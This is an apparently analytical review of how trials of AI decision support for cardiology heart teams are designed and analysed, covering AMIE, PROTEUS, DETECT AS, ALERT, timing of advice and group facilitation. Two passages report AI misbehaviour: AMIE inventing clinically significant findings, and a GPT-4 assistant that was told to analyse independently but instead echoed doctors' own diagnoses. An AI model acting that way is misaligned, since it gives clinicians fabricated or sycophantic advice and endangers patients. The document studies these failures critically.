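The overall preference is the weakest of these results. O'Sullivan and colleagues report a P value of 0.02, but from a test meant for two separate groups. The 50 wins and the 35 wins come from the same 107 comparisons, so a win for one side rules out a win for the other. A sign test on the 85 comparisons that had a winner gives a P value of about 0.13. The evidence is better for errors and missing content because the researchers used a test designed for paired answers, which gave P values of 0.033 and 0.0021.

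None of the tests described accounts for nine cardiologists having written all 214 assessments, about 24 each. This matters less than in the Chinese trial because AMIE's help was assigned patient by patient, so a careful cardiologist's assessments should appear in both groups. But AMIE may help some cardiologists more than others, and nine is a small number from which to judge the average benefit.

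Only one specialist rated each pair of assessments, so the study could not measure how often a second would have agreed. The specialists worked at the clinic where AMIE's instructions were developed, though different people developed them. In their comments, the specialists praised the assisted assessments as more comprehensive and criticised some for excessive detail. Length and style might have revealed which assessments had AI help. A future trial should ask raters to guess which ones did, and should report how often they were right.

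Cardiologists reported that AMIE made up clinically significant information in 6.5% of cases. This is probably an undercount, because they could report only what they noticed. In one case, AMIE described an abnormality of the heart muscle that was not in the scan report, then withdrew the claim when the cardiologist questioned it. In another, it treated two measurements of pumping function as contradictory. Both were correct, but the patient had been treated between the tests and AMIE did not have the dates. A past-case study should preserve the order and timing of tests, even if it has to remove the actual dates for privacy.

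The cardiologists thought AMIE saved time in about half of the cases and caused delay in 19%, but studies should also measure the time taken. O'Sullivan and colleagues cite an earlier trial of GPT-4 on six invented cases, in which doctors took 519 seconds per case with the model and 565 without, a difference that chance could explain. Their diagnostic scores were also nearly equal, at 76% with the model and 74% without it, but GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher, so the doctors who used it gained little of its advantage. The AMIE ratings compared only doctors with and without help. Including the algorithm's own answers in the blinded rating would reveal this kind of loss and require only more of the raters' time.

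The AMIE records are now public, which makes the result easier to check. But later models may have been trained on these records, so a future trial should use new cases.

### A second look with hindsight

*The impact of artificial intelligence-driven risk prediction on clinical decisions* describes another study design, this one for heart failure. Ten Broeke, Boonstra and colleagues (2026) plan to have 80 clinicians from eight hospitals judge 375 written cases based on real patients. The clinicians will make decisions for patients in the emergency department, at hospital discharge and at an outpatient clinic. The study is part of AI4HF, a project developing models to predict risk in heart failure.

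Clinicians will each judge 25 vignettes three times, first alone, then with a model's prediction, and finally with up to five years of data on what happened to the patient. The final decision is the reference standard. The study will test whether the predictions move clinicians' decisions closer to the ones they make with hindsight.

This avoids convening an expert panel, but it brings back the problems of judging decisions by outcomes. A clinician who knows that the patient died may reject a choice that was right given the evidence at the time. The person setting the standard has also answered twice before, and so may be reluctant to admit a mistake.

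The prediction also always comes second, and the design has no control for clinicians who would change their minds on a second reading anyway.

The plan yields 2,000 first decisions, an average of about five per vignette. With 25 vignettes per clinician and an ICC of 0.05, the design effect is 2.2, so for an overall estimate the 2,000 decisions are equivalent to about 900 independent ones. These must be divided among several models. The binomial tests that Ten Broeke and colleagues plan would be too optimistic unless they account for clustering by clinician.

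### From single doctors to teams

Neither AMIE nor the AI4HF models advised a team in these studies, and a benefit for individual doctors may not carry over to teams. A sceptical surgeon could stop colleagues from following bad advice, but a cardiologist who already favours a stent could cite the program's matching advice to persuade the team. To find out which happens, researchers need to record each member's private vote before and after the discussion, as in the Chinese trial, as well as the team's decision.

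The whole team has to be in the same condition for a given case, because if only the surgeon sees the advice, the others will soon hear about it. Each case therefore produces one team decision per condition, however many specialists take part. Repeating the AMIE trial with four-member teams would take 856 individual reviews instead of 214, plus discussion time, to get the same 107 comparisons.

Algorithm trials have one advantage over the Chinese trial, because advice can be switched off, whereas a team's training can't be undone. Each team can judge half of its cases with the algorithm and half without, while another team judges the same cases the other way round. A team that leans towards surgery will do so in both halves, so the bias largely cancels, which removes much of the penalty from the design effect.

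These experiments need many teams, because some teams will gain more from the AI's advice than others. Suppose the true benefit varies between teams with a standard deviation of five percentage points. This variation alone adds a standard error of 1.4 points to the estimated average benefit with 12 teams, and 3.5 points with two. Having each team review more cases will not reduce it.

Switching the advice on and off also creates a risk of carry-over. After 40 cases with an algorithm that favours surgery for patients with diabetes, a team may apply the same rule when the advice is off, so its unassisted decisions would still reflect the algorithm. To check for this, researchers can have half the teams start with the advice and half without it, then compare the two groups' unassisted decisions. If these differ, the safest baseline is the decisions teams made before they saw any advice.

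## Randomised trials with live patients

A trial with live patients is needed to show whether AI advice changes the treatment people receive and how they fare afterwards, because reviews of past cases can only show whether it changes what a team recommends. A silent study should come first to confirm that the software works on the hospital's own data. The trial has the same carry-over problem as a past-case experiment but fewer ways to address it, because each patient has only one team.

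### What to randomise

Researchers can randomise patients, meetings, clinicians or hospitals, or the date each hospital starts using the software. With any of these, the control group can receive some of the benefit, a problem called contamination.

| Unit | How advice reaches the control group | Other weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | The team remembers advice from the previous case | The team knows which cases come with advice |
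| Meeting | The team remembers earlier meetings | Staff who know the schedule can move patients |
| Clinician | Colleagues talk and share patients | Heart teams decide jointly |
| Hospital | Staff occasionally work at both | There are few hospitals, and they differ |
| Start date | Staff hear about the software early | Other changes over time look like its effect |

Advice leaks to control patients fastest when patients are the unit of randomisation, because the team may discuss a control patient minutes after seeing advice on a similar case. Suppose the advice raises the share of good decisions by 10 percentage points, but control patients get 30% of that benefit second-hand. The trial will then measure a difference of 7 points, and detecting 7 points instead of 10 takes about twice as many patients (1 / 0.7² = 2.04). Randomising groups of 20 patients would require a similar increase if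 the intraclass correlation were 0.05, since the design effect would be 1.95. Extra patients make up for clustering, but they do not correct the underestimate caused by leakage.

In a stepped-wedge trial, every hospital starts without the tool, and hospitals adopt it one after another in random order. *Efficacy of HEAR and HEART score* (Charpentier, Roy and colleagues, 2022) describes a planned trial of this kind for a rule that helps emergency doctors assess chest pain. Every hospital eventually gets the tool, which makes recruitment easier. For heart teams, the risk is that practice changes during the trial. For example, the lower age limit for TAVI in the 2025 European guidelines would have led to more TAVI with or without an algorithm. The analysis therefore has to compare hospitals with and without the tool during the same months.

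### Alerts randomised by clinician

The DETECT AS trial tested electronic messages sent to clinicians who had ordered a heart ultrasound that suggested severe aortic stenosis. Each message gave the finding and the guideline's recommendations for that patient. Tanguturi, Abou-Karam and Cheng (2025) report in *Electronic Provider Notification to Facilitate the Recognition and Management* that the trial assigned 144 clinicians to receive these messages and 141 to usual care. Each clinician stayed in one group throughout, so those in the usual-care group had no earlier alerts to draw on.

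Within a year, 48.2% of the 496 patients in the alert group received a new valve, compared with 37.2% of the 443 in the control group (odds ratio 1.62, 95% confidence interval 1.13 to 2.32).

The published P value is 0.009. A test that treated all 939 patients as independent would give about 0.0007. If clustering explains the whole gap, the design effect was about 1.7, and the patients provided as much information as about 550 independent ones. That is a large design effect for an average of only 3.3 patients per clinician. Some clinicians may have had far more patients than others, or their habits may differ a great deal. Trials with small clusters may therefore still need to allow for clustering when setting their sample size.

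Krigel (2025), in *Electronic Alerts Improve Treatment Rates of Valvular Heart Disease*, reports that patients in the alert group also lived an average of 12 days longer during the first year. This figure leaves out survival after that year, so it does not estimate how much the alerts lengthened lives overall.

ALERT, a larger trial of the same idea, shows why safety monitoring matters even when an intervention is only a message. *Automated Alerts to Improve Timely Evaluation and Treatment of Valvular Heart Disease* (Batchelor, Lindman and Coylewright, 2026) reports on 765 clinicians and 2,016 ultrasounds from patients with aortic stenosis or a leaking mitral valve. With alerts, 13.4% of patients had a valve procedure within 90 days, compared with 9.6% without, and 22.7% saw a heart team, compared with 17.9%.

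The main result was a win ratio, for which the researchers compared each patient in the alert group with each control patient. The patient who had a valve procedure first won, and if neither had one, the patient with the earlier heart team visit won. The alert group had 1.27 wins for every loss. Deaths did not count as losses. The American College of Cardiology's *ALERT* (2026) reports 43 deaths in the alert group and 18 in the control group.

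The alert group was larger, but the death rates still differed, at about 3.8% with alerts and 2.0% without. A simple test that ignores clustering gives a P value of about 0.02. The alerts probably did not cause this difference through extra procedures. The alert group had about 20 more deaths than the control rate would predict, and about 43 more procedures, so nearly half of those procedures would have had to be fatal. Chance or sicker patients in the alert group seem more likely explanations. Clinicians in the alert group contributed an average of 3.0 ultrasounds each, compared with 2.3 in the control group, so the two groups of patients may have differed. This is a general risk of randomising clinicians, because patients enter the trial after their doctor has been assigned to a group.

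### An online heart team during the angiogram

A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new method is at most slightly worse than the old one. Researchers usually run one because the new method is quicker or cheaper. Before the trial starts, they set a margin, which is the largest loss they would accept. The new method passes if the confidence interval rules out a loss that large.

EHEART compared two ways to hold a heart team meeting, neither involving AI. *Real-Time Heart Team for Revascularization in Complex Coronary Artery Disease* (2026) describes 490 patients with left main or three-vessel disease at three centres. For half of them, the team met online during the angiogram. For the others, it met face to face afterwards.

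| | Online, during angiogram | Face to face, later |
|---|---|---|
| Median wait for treatment | 2 days | 5 days |
| Second catheter procedure | 12.5% | 98.9% |
| High workload for specialists | 5.3% | 29.0% |
| Average discussion | 4.0 minutes | 3.4 minutes |
| Specialists and patient decided together | 2.0% | 11.5% |
| Major events within a year | 8.2% | 10.6% |

The major events were death, heart attack, stroke, unplanned procedures and readmission for chest pain. The difference in event rate was −2.45 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −7.61 to 2.71, so the online meeting might have prevented up to 7.6 events per 100 patients or caused up to 2.7.

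The published P value for non-inferiority is below 0.001. With this interval, that implies a margin of at least 5.7 points, wide enough to accept an event rate of 16% instead of 10.6%. The interval is therefore more informative than the finding of non-inferiority. Researchers should also justify their margin before the trial. *Team-based Interventional Triage in Acute Coronary Syndrome* (2024), the analysis plan for the TRACTION trial of team-based triage for acute coronary patients, does this in a separate section.

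The gain in speed is convincing, but part of it comes from the trial's design, because a patient who leaves the catheter laboratory before the team meets has to come back for a stent. In ordinary practice, many patients get a stent immediately with no team discussion, so a real-time heart team would save less time there. The trial excluded patients who had refused one of the procedures or could not have it, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Feasibility and Effectiveness of a Real-time Heart Team Approach in Complex CAD*.

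The drawback was that patients took less part in the decision. Someone lying on a catheter table is in a poor position to weigh a stent against open-heart surgery, and joint decisions with patients, already rare, almost disappeared. A trial of an algorithm could easily reduce patients' involvement in the same way if it measured only speed and complications.

### AI support for reading heart scans

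PROTEUS tested AI advice to doctors who interpret stress echocardiograms, ultrasound films of the heart at rest and under stress. Heart muscle with a poor blood supply moves less well under stress, so doctors use the films to decide whether to refer the patient for an angiogram. The software, EchoGo Pro, classifies the probability of severe coronary disease as high or low.

In *PROTEUS Study*, Woodward, Bajre and colleagues (2023) planned to randomise individual patients and send every scan to the software, but return the report only for patients in the AI group. They defined a referral as correct if the angiogram showed disease that warranted treatment, and set the non-inferiority margin at a loss of 0.05 in AUC.

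The trial randomised 2,341 patients at 20 British hospitals and followed 2,213 for six months. The European Society of Cardiology (2024) gives these counts:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Referred, disease confirmed | 34 | 27 |
| Referred, no disease needing treatment | 15 | 9 |
| Not referred, heart attack or cardiac death within six months | 19 | 22 |

Doctors with AI therefore referred 34 of the 53 patients who turned out to need referral (64%), and doctors without AI referred 27 of 49 (55%). Severe disease that caused no event within six months could still have been missed in either group.

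The published AUC was 0.63 with AI and 0.55 without. The reported difference was 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.22 to 0.39; Medicom, 2024). The interval includes losses of more than 0.05 with AI, so the trial did not show non-inferiority. It also did not show that AI made decisions worse.

Those AUCs are hard to reconcile with the counts. For a yes-or-no decision, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity (the share of patients without disease whom doctors did not refer). The counts therefore give AUCs of about 0.81 with AI and 0.77 without. The difference is 0.04, with an approximate interval from −0.05 to 0.14, whose lower end is almost exactly on the margin. The published figures must come from a different calculation, and their interval may be wider because it allows for differences between hospitals.

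The result also depends on the significance level. With the simple calculation, the trial would pass the one-sided 5% test planned in the protocol but narrowly fail the stricter published criterion, which uses the lower end of a 95% interval. A protocol for a non-inferiority trial therefore has to fix the formula, the treatment of clusters and the significance level, as well as the margin.

The underlying problem was that too few patients had disease. The planners had assumed one patient with disease for every 12 without, or about 170 among those followed, but there were 102. They had also assumed an AUC of 0.95 in both groups, based on an earlier test in which doctors read stored scans. The researchers attribute the shortage of patients with disease to a referral rate of 8% rather than the expected 15%, although 85 referrals among 2,213 patients is under 4%.

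Many doctors in the AI group also got no usable advice. *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* (Mahdavi, White and colleagues, 2026) reports that the software rejected 222 of 854 scans (26%) because of poor image quality. If advice can affect only three-quarters of decisions, its average effect shrinks by about a quarter. This makes superiority harder to show and non-inferiority easier, because two groups that receive much the same care will have similar results. A non-inferiority trial should report results for all randomised patients and, separately, for those whose doctors received the advice as planned.

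The most quoted finding is that in hospitals that do few of these scans, the AUC was 0.58 with AI and 0.33 without, a difference of 0.25 (interval −0.02 to 0.62). Xi and Shroff (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-augmented decision-making failed to show non-inferiority compared to clinician judgment alone*, call this difference significant, but the interval includes zero. The European Society of Cardiology went further in its announcement and credited the AI with improving decisions by less experienced clinicians, though a hospital that does few scans may employ very experienced ones.

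The protocol listed nine subgroup analyses. If the AI had no effect on anyone and the nine were independent, there would still be a 37% chance that at least one reached P < 0.05. *PROTEUS*, from Ultromics, which makes the software, describes the finding as hypothesis-generating, which is about right. A new trial in low-volume hospitals could test it.

The age comparison in DETECT AS also calls for caution. Elmariah, Abou-Karam and colleagues (2026), in *Electronic Provider Notification Mitigates Age Disparities*, report that alerts helped most above the age of 80 (odds ratio 1.89, P = 0.007) and had no clear effect below 65 (1.28, P = 0.39). These P values don't test whether the two effects differ, and a rough test of the difference gives P = 0.3.

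### Why deaths and strokes need far larger trials

For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% level, with no clustering, a trial needs approximately:

patients per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates in the two groups. If an algorithm raises the share of good decisions from 75% to 85%, a trial with decision quality as its main outcome needs about 250 patients per group to detect the improvement.

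Suppose each corrected decision lowers that patient's risk of death or stroke within a year by five percentage points. This assumption is generous, since under SYNTAX score II 2020 a mortality difference below 4.5 points at *five* years counts as equipoise. Only one patient in ten has a corrected decision, so the average risk falls by half a point, say from 5% to 4.5%. Detecting that difference takes about 28,400 patients per group, more than 100 times as many.

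Real trials also show that a change in procedures can be detected with fewer patients than a change in clinical outcomes. In Fusion, which tested software that estimates blood flow from a CT scan, 528 patients were enough to show that unnecessary angiograms fell from 39% to 22% (Hodson, 2026, *Trial Shows FFRCT Analysis Reduces Unnecessary Invasive Heart Procedures*). ALL-RISE compared a similar calculation from the angiogram with a pressure wire in 1,930 patients. The combined rate of deaths, heart attacks and unplanned procedures was 6.9% with the software and 7.1% with the wire, but the confidence interval ranged from a hazard 30% lower with the software to one 39% higher (CathWorks, 2026, *Landmark ALL-RISE® Trial Results Presented at ACC.26*).

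Pooling trials can help, but only if the patients are comparable. In a 2026 meta-analysis, Lin and colleagues found 16% fewer deaths with AI decision support in cardiology, or one death prevented for every 32 patients. These figures imply that about 20% of the control patients died, so they were probably much sicker than most patients a heart team discusses. Few of the trials had a sham-AI control, such as a screen of the same length and style without patient-specific advice. Such a control would separate the effect of the advice from the effect of making clinicians look at a case twice.

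A better process can also leave outcomes unchanged for good reasons. In EHEART, the shares of patients who had PCI, CABG and medicines were similar in both groups, so there was little reason for survival to differ. When neither treatment is clearly better for a patient, a clearer discussion may help them choose without affecting how long they live. Sometimes equal outcomes are the goal. In FLAVOUR II, patients assessed with an AI technique had about 10% fewer procedures than those assessed with ultrasound inside the artery, and did about as well (American College of Cardiology, *A Novel AI-Powered Imaging Technique Shows Promise in Evaluating Patients for PCI*, 2025).

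Decision quality, judged by a blinded panel, is the realistic main outcome for a first heart team trial. The trial should still report deaths, strokes and repeat procedures as safety measures, with confidence intervals so that readers do not mistake "no significant difference" for evidence of safety.

### Consent and safety rules

Every patient in PROTEUS gave consent, including permission for Ultromics to use their data commercially. Patients did not know which group they were in. Doctors did, but under the protocol they were asked not to share the AI report with the patient or with colleagues who might do later tests, unless there was a clinical need. This kept the report from influencing the angiogram that the researchers used to judge the referral.

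*A Randomized Trial Evaluating Automated Notifications for the Identification and Treatment* (Batchelor, Lindman and colleagues, 2025) describes a waiver of consent for both patients and clinicians in the ALERT trial. Most hospitals sent staff a letter explaining how to opt out, while one started the alerts without warning. Telling clinicians about a trial can change how the control group behaves, which is a scientific reason not to tell them. That reason is much weaker for a heart team, whose members have to record private votes and would almost certainly notice the study.

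A waiver of consent is easier to defend for a reminder to follow guidelines than for advice that could lead to open-heart surgery instead of a stent. Researchers who randomise individual patients to such advice should normally ask for their consent. If they randomise hospitals, patients can't easily avoid the software, but they can still ask the team to decide without it and refuse the use of their data.

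An independent safety board should see deaths and serious complications by group while the trial is running. PROTEUS had such a board, but its protocol required reports only of adverse events "related" to the study. That rule works better for drug side effects, such as a rash, than for harm from advice, which is harder to trace. If software wrongly reassures a doctor and the patient has a heart attack three months later, the hospital may never connect the two. A heart team trial would be safer if it reported every death, stroke and emergency procedure, and had reviewers who don't know the patient's group check whether a different decision might have prevented each one.

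The protocol needs to include the stopping rules. Testing for benefit five times at the 5% level raises the risk of a false positive to about 14%, so early analyses require a stricter threshold. Pausing a trial for possible harm should require weaker evidence than stopping it for benefit. If deaths are as unbalanced as in ALERT, a monitoring board should at least pause recruitment and examine the causes, even though the imbalance might be due to chance.

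Interim checks can also help correct a badly planned sample size. PROTEUS had a check scheduled after 750 patients to compare the actual share of patients with severe disease with the share assumed in planning. The steering committee could then adjust the target sample size. Such a check is harmless if it uses pooled data and does not compare the groups.

### Software updates and medical-device status

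Software can be replaced before a trial of it is finished. PROTEUS recruited from 2021 to 2023 and reported in 2024, and language models change much faster than that. Its protocol specified whichever version of EchoGo Pro had regulatory clearance and was in routine use at the time. This is realistic for clinical practice, but if the version changes during the trial, the result is an average across versions and may not be accurate for any of them.

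A heart team trial should use the same version of the AI throughout, as a silent study does. If a fault or a withdrawn model forces an update, randomisation can continue because both groups will still include patients from before and after the change. The results should then be reported separately for each version.

The software's legal status affects what the trial may do. EchoGo Pro had a CE mark, which allows a device to be sold in Europe but does not prove that it improves decisions, and its maker had a legal duty to monitor its performance. A hospital's own prompt for a general chatbot has no CE mark and no maker with that duty. The EU generally treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to guide an individual's treatment. US law exempts some decision-support software from device regulation if clinicians can review the basis for each recommendation themselves, but it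 does not exempt software that analyses medical images. A trial of an uncleared device may need permission from the regulator as well as an ethics committee.

### What the reporting guidelines ask for

Three checklists cover most of what a reader needs to know about such a study. DECIDE-AI (2022) is for small, early studies in live care. It covers who used the software and after what training, how often they followed its advice, what errors and harms occurred, and whether anyone modified the software during the study. For larger trials, SPIRIT-AI (2020) covers the protocol and CONSORT-AI (2020) covers the published results.

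Under both, researchers should report the software's version and intended use, how they select and prepare its input, and what happens when the input is missing or unusable. They should also report how the output reaches the clinician and contributes to the decision, and how they analyse the software's errors. For a heart team, that means publishing the case template and the prompt, and saying who fills in the template and when the advice appears.

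The PROTEUS protocol by Woodward and colleagues follows SPIRIT-AI and states that accredited staff at Ultromics check the heart outlines drawn by the software before the report goes back to the hospital, within 15 to 20 minutes. PROTEUS therefore tested the software together with the company's staff, and a hospital that installed the software without them would not be using what the trial tested.

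The checklists specify what a trial should report but do not set standards for its quality. They set no minimum sample size or acceptable margin, so a trial with six clusters and a main outcome chosen to produce a favourable result could satisfy every item.

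## Choosing when and how advice appears to the team

The same algorithm could help one heart team and mislead another if the two teams see its advice in different ways. One hospital might print the recommendation in the papers for the meeting, where the surgeon reads it the night before. Another might hold it back until every member has voted. A trial of an algorithm therefore also tests one particular interface, which combines several choices:

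| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| When the advice appears | In the papers; at the start of the discussion; after private votes; on request |
| Who sees it | The chair; everyone |
| What it consists of | A recommendation; predicted risks under two treatments; guideline passages; a summary of the record |
| Whether it comes with reasons | Yes; no |

These options alone make 4 × 2 × 4 × 2 = 64 interfaces. To avoid the Chinese trial's problem of changing several things at once, researchers can change one choice at a time or cross two of them. For example, they could combine two timings with two forms of advice and assign a quarter of the cases to each combination, so that every case counts towards both comparisons. This works well if timing has much the same effect for both forms. Testing whether it does takes about four times as many cases as detecting the average effect of timing, even if the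 difference between the two effects is as large as that average.

### The meetings that advice has to fit into

Heart teams don't have time for some of these interfaces. In *Perceived Potential and Challenges of Supporting Coronary Artery Disease Treatment Decisions* (2026), Sauro, Bajgain and colleagues report on a group discussion with nine people in Alberta and interviews with three more, all held in 2022. Eight of the 12 were cardiologists or surgeons. One interventional cardiologist described getting the list of patients the day before, looking at the films in the evening, then spending perhaps five minutes on each patient, often without ever having met them. Another said that overloaded doctors favour whatever gives a definitive answer sooner. An AI recommendation can offer such an answer, so overloaded teams may be the most likely to accept one unchecked. But the participants had not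 used the tool they were discussing, and 12 people are too few to show how common their views are.

*Unremarkable AI* (Yang, Steinfeld and Zimmerman, 2019) describes an attempt to fit predictions into existing meetings at hospitals that implant mechanical heart pumps. Clinicians there considered most cases straightforward and saw no need to consult a program, and the senior doctors who made the decisions rarely did so at a computer. The researchers therefore built software that prepared the meeting's slides and put a small survival chart in the corner of each patient's slide. They wanted the team to be able to ignore the chart when it matched the team's view and to slow down when it did not.

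The hospitals would not let the researchers show predictions for current patients, so they presented a made-up case at meetings in two hospitals and interviewed 17 clinicians at three hospitals. The responses suggested that clinicians were more likely to notice and accept advice placed in their usual slides, but the study could not show whether the chart would change a real decision.

Gibbs (2026), in *Heart teams and AI assistants*, analysed 120 conversations in which doctors and nurses used an AI assistant to look up European guidelines. The conversations averaged 5.5 messages and covered guideline passages, risk scores, heart tracings and drugs. The abstract concludes that success depends more on interaction design and workflow than on sophisticated algorithms, but the study had no comparison group and did not assess the decisions. It does show that clinicians will use such an assistant.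 Several rounds of questions would be hard to fit into a five-minute discussion, so the assistant may be more useful for preparing cases.

### Before or after members form a view

Including advice in the pre-meeting papers gives members time to check it. If the program finds mention of a widened aorta in a CT report, someone can look at the scan before the meeting. The danger is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. This can be especially harmful in a group because everyone starts from the same answer.

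Suppose three specialists each choose the right treatment for 80% of patients and make their mistakes independently. A majority vote is then right more often than any of them:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6%

If all three specialists adopt advice that is right for 85% of patients, each becomes more accurate, but the team's accuracy falls from 89.6% to 85%. Real specialists share some of their mistakes, so the loss would be smaller. Showing the advice only after private votes, as in a staged reveal, can avoid this loss.

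The best evidence on timing comes from individual doctors. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 US doctors work through written diagnostic cases using a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Those who wrote their own answers first scored 75% before seeing the analysis and 82% after. The difference between the two timings was 3.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), so the trial does not establish which is better. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16).

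A 2026 review of 45 studies found one other comparison of timing, which also favoured giving the advice first (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*).

These results may not carry over to heart teams. GPT-4 alone scored about 90% in the trial, higher than either group of doctors. When advice is that good, any design that makes doctors follow it more closely will look like an improvement. Nobody has shown that an algorithm outperforms heart teams by a similar margin. The doctors also spent more than ten minutes on each case, about twice as long as the Alberta cardiologist described.

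The trial revealed a second kind of anchoring, in which the AI's advice shifted towards the doctors' opinions. Doctors in the AI-second group pasted their own answers into the program along with the case. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyse the case independently first, but the transcripts suggested that it did not, according to the preprint *From Tool to Teammate* (2025). In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen them and 3% when it had not. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that, in tests of eight models, doctors' stated views could make the AI's advice better or worse.

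If a heart team says to the program that the team favours a stent, the program may repeat that opinion with supporting arguments. Storing the program's advice before anyone votes, as in a silent study, prevents this.

Advice on request interrupts the meeting least, but the team has to notice that it needs help. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three experiments on second opinions about an AI's recommendation. When participants always saw a second opinion, they followed less bad advice from the AI but also ignored more good advice. When they could choose whether to ask a peer, they sometimes followed less bad advice without ignoring more good advice. But a team that is confident and wrong may never ask. Researchers running a trial of advice on request therefore have to score every case, including those in which nobody asked. If they only compared cases with a request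 to cases without one, they would mostly be comparing hard cases with easy ones.

### The chair or the whole room

If only the chair sees the advice, the others can form their own views, and the chair can raise a fact that everyone has missed. But the chair can withhold advice they dislike, or present advice they like as their own opinion, which colleagues may find harder to challenge. Showing the advice to everyone prevents this. Yang and colleagues speculated that it might also help junior staff to disagree, because they could point to the prediction instead of claiming to know better than a senior doctor. But shared advice could also make dissent harder when it supports the senior doctor.

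Seating can affect who is able to read a display. At one of the heart pump hospitals, people sat by rank along a table for 40, and only those near the head joined the discussion. Most of the others sat too far from the screen to read it. A hospital that wants everyone to see the advice may need to print it.

Few experiments have tested AI help for groups, and the largest used members of the public. Two of the experiments used a hidden profile task, in which each member has some facts the others lack and the best option becomes clear only when the group combines them. Groups usually spend too much time discussing facts that everybody already has. Heart teams face a similar problem, since the surgeon may know which vessels are available for grafting and the referring cardiologist may know what the patient wants.

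Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates in a text chat. Some groups had no AI. In others, each member received private messages from an AI assistant, or one assistant wrote to the whole group. The assistants did not know who the best candidate was and made no recommendation. They summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and suggested alternatives when a group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. A group succeeded only if all three members chose the best candidate. The paper gives the counts in the first row below, and its odds ratios for unanimous votes imply the others:

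| | No assistant | Private messages | Messages to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chose the best candidate | 15 of 46 (33%) | 26 of 46 (57%) | 26 of 46 (57%) |
| All chose the same wrong candidate | 8 of 46 (17%) | 11 of 46 (24%) | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed | 23 of 46 (50%) | 9 of 46 (20%) | 8 of 46 (17%) |

The assistants raised the success rate (P = 0.009 for both kinds combined), mainly by producing more agreement. Among the groups that agreed, 65% were right without an assistant, 70% with private messages and 68% with group messages. Unanimous mistakes also became somewhat more common, though this could be due to chance. This matters for a heart team because a member who still disagrees may be the only person who can stop a wrong decision.

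Private and group messages led to the same success rate. But groups with a shared assistant mentioned an average of 2.3 of the six facts about the best candidate that only one member knew, compared with 1.7 for groups without an assistant. Groups with private messages mentioned 1.9, which was not a significant improvement over no assistant.

Mentioning more facts does not guarantee a better decision. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 281 groups of five to choose a host city for a sporting event. A GPT-4o facilitator got groups to share more information, but neither it nor a human facilitator significantly improved their choices. The two experiments used different models, tasks and group sizes, so it is hard to say why only one showed a benefit. A heart team trial should record both whether someone mentions a crucial fact and whether the team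 takes it into account when deciding.

Differences in rank also make it harder to choose how advice should appear. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put 96 people into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". When an AI posted its own arguments against the majority view, juniors were more satisfied with the discussion. When juniors could also send objections privately to the AI, which reworded them and posted them as its own, they took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied. According to *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), the seniors dismissed the messages because they seemed to come from a machine, so the juniors saw their own views ignored. An anonymous channel for dissent may therefore fail in a heart team if senior members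 don't take the AI seriously.

There is even less evidence from clinical teams. In *Human-AI teaming*, Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023) observed 45 teams of intensive care doctors and nurses treating simulated patients. In the better teams, members were more likely than expected to suggest a new explanation or voice a doubt just after consulting an AI device. But the device was a self-adjusting ventilator, and because every team had one, the study can't show that it caused anyone to speak up.

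Other research on clinical meetings has measured only whether AI agrees with the team. *Chat GPT Performance in Multi-Disciplinary Boards* compared ChatGPT's recommendations with a tumour board's decisions for 100 cancer patients, but didn't test how the advice would affect the board. (The abstract reports 76.4% agreement and a kappa of 0.764, which can't both be right because kappa corrects for chance agreement.) Simulated meetings would be a safe place to test advice on whole teams, but Shaikh and Eppich (2026), in *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming*, argue that healthcare simulation still treats AI as a tool rather than as part of the team.

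### A recommendation, two risks or a summary

A recommendation is quick to read and easy to follow, whether it is right or wrong. Jackson and colleagues found one study that compared prescriptive advice, which tells clinicians what to do, with descriptive advice, which only gives them information. In that study, prescriptive advice made clinicians agree with the AI more often, which helps only if the extra agreement is mostly with good advice.

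*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which less directive advice was not safer. The researchers asked 228 US critical care physicians to choose fluids and blood pressure drugs for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They deliberately used complex cases, in which the AI was often wrong, and a panel of five experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand.

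| What physicians saw | Chose a best-rated treatment | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| No advice | 47.1% | – |

Physicians did significantly better with one recommendation than with a list of options to avoid. None of the three displays was significantly better than no advice, though the single recommendation came close (P = 0.077). A trial that compared the displays only with each other could not have shown whether any of them helped.

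Physicians who saw a single recommendation seem to have used it as a starting point. When the recommendation was poor, they often chose a treatment one step away from it, such as a little more fluid or a lower dose. Some said the advice had made them think harder about the case. By contrast, when a list of options to avoid wrongly included good treatments, physicians chose the listed treatments in 4.1% of decisions, compared with 15.5% without advice.

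A heart team has less room to adjust a bad recommendation. It can change which arteries to treat, but switching from a stent to open-heart surgery is a large change. So the advantage of a single recommendation may not apply to heart teams.

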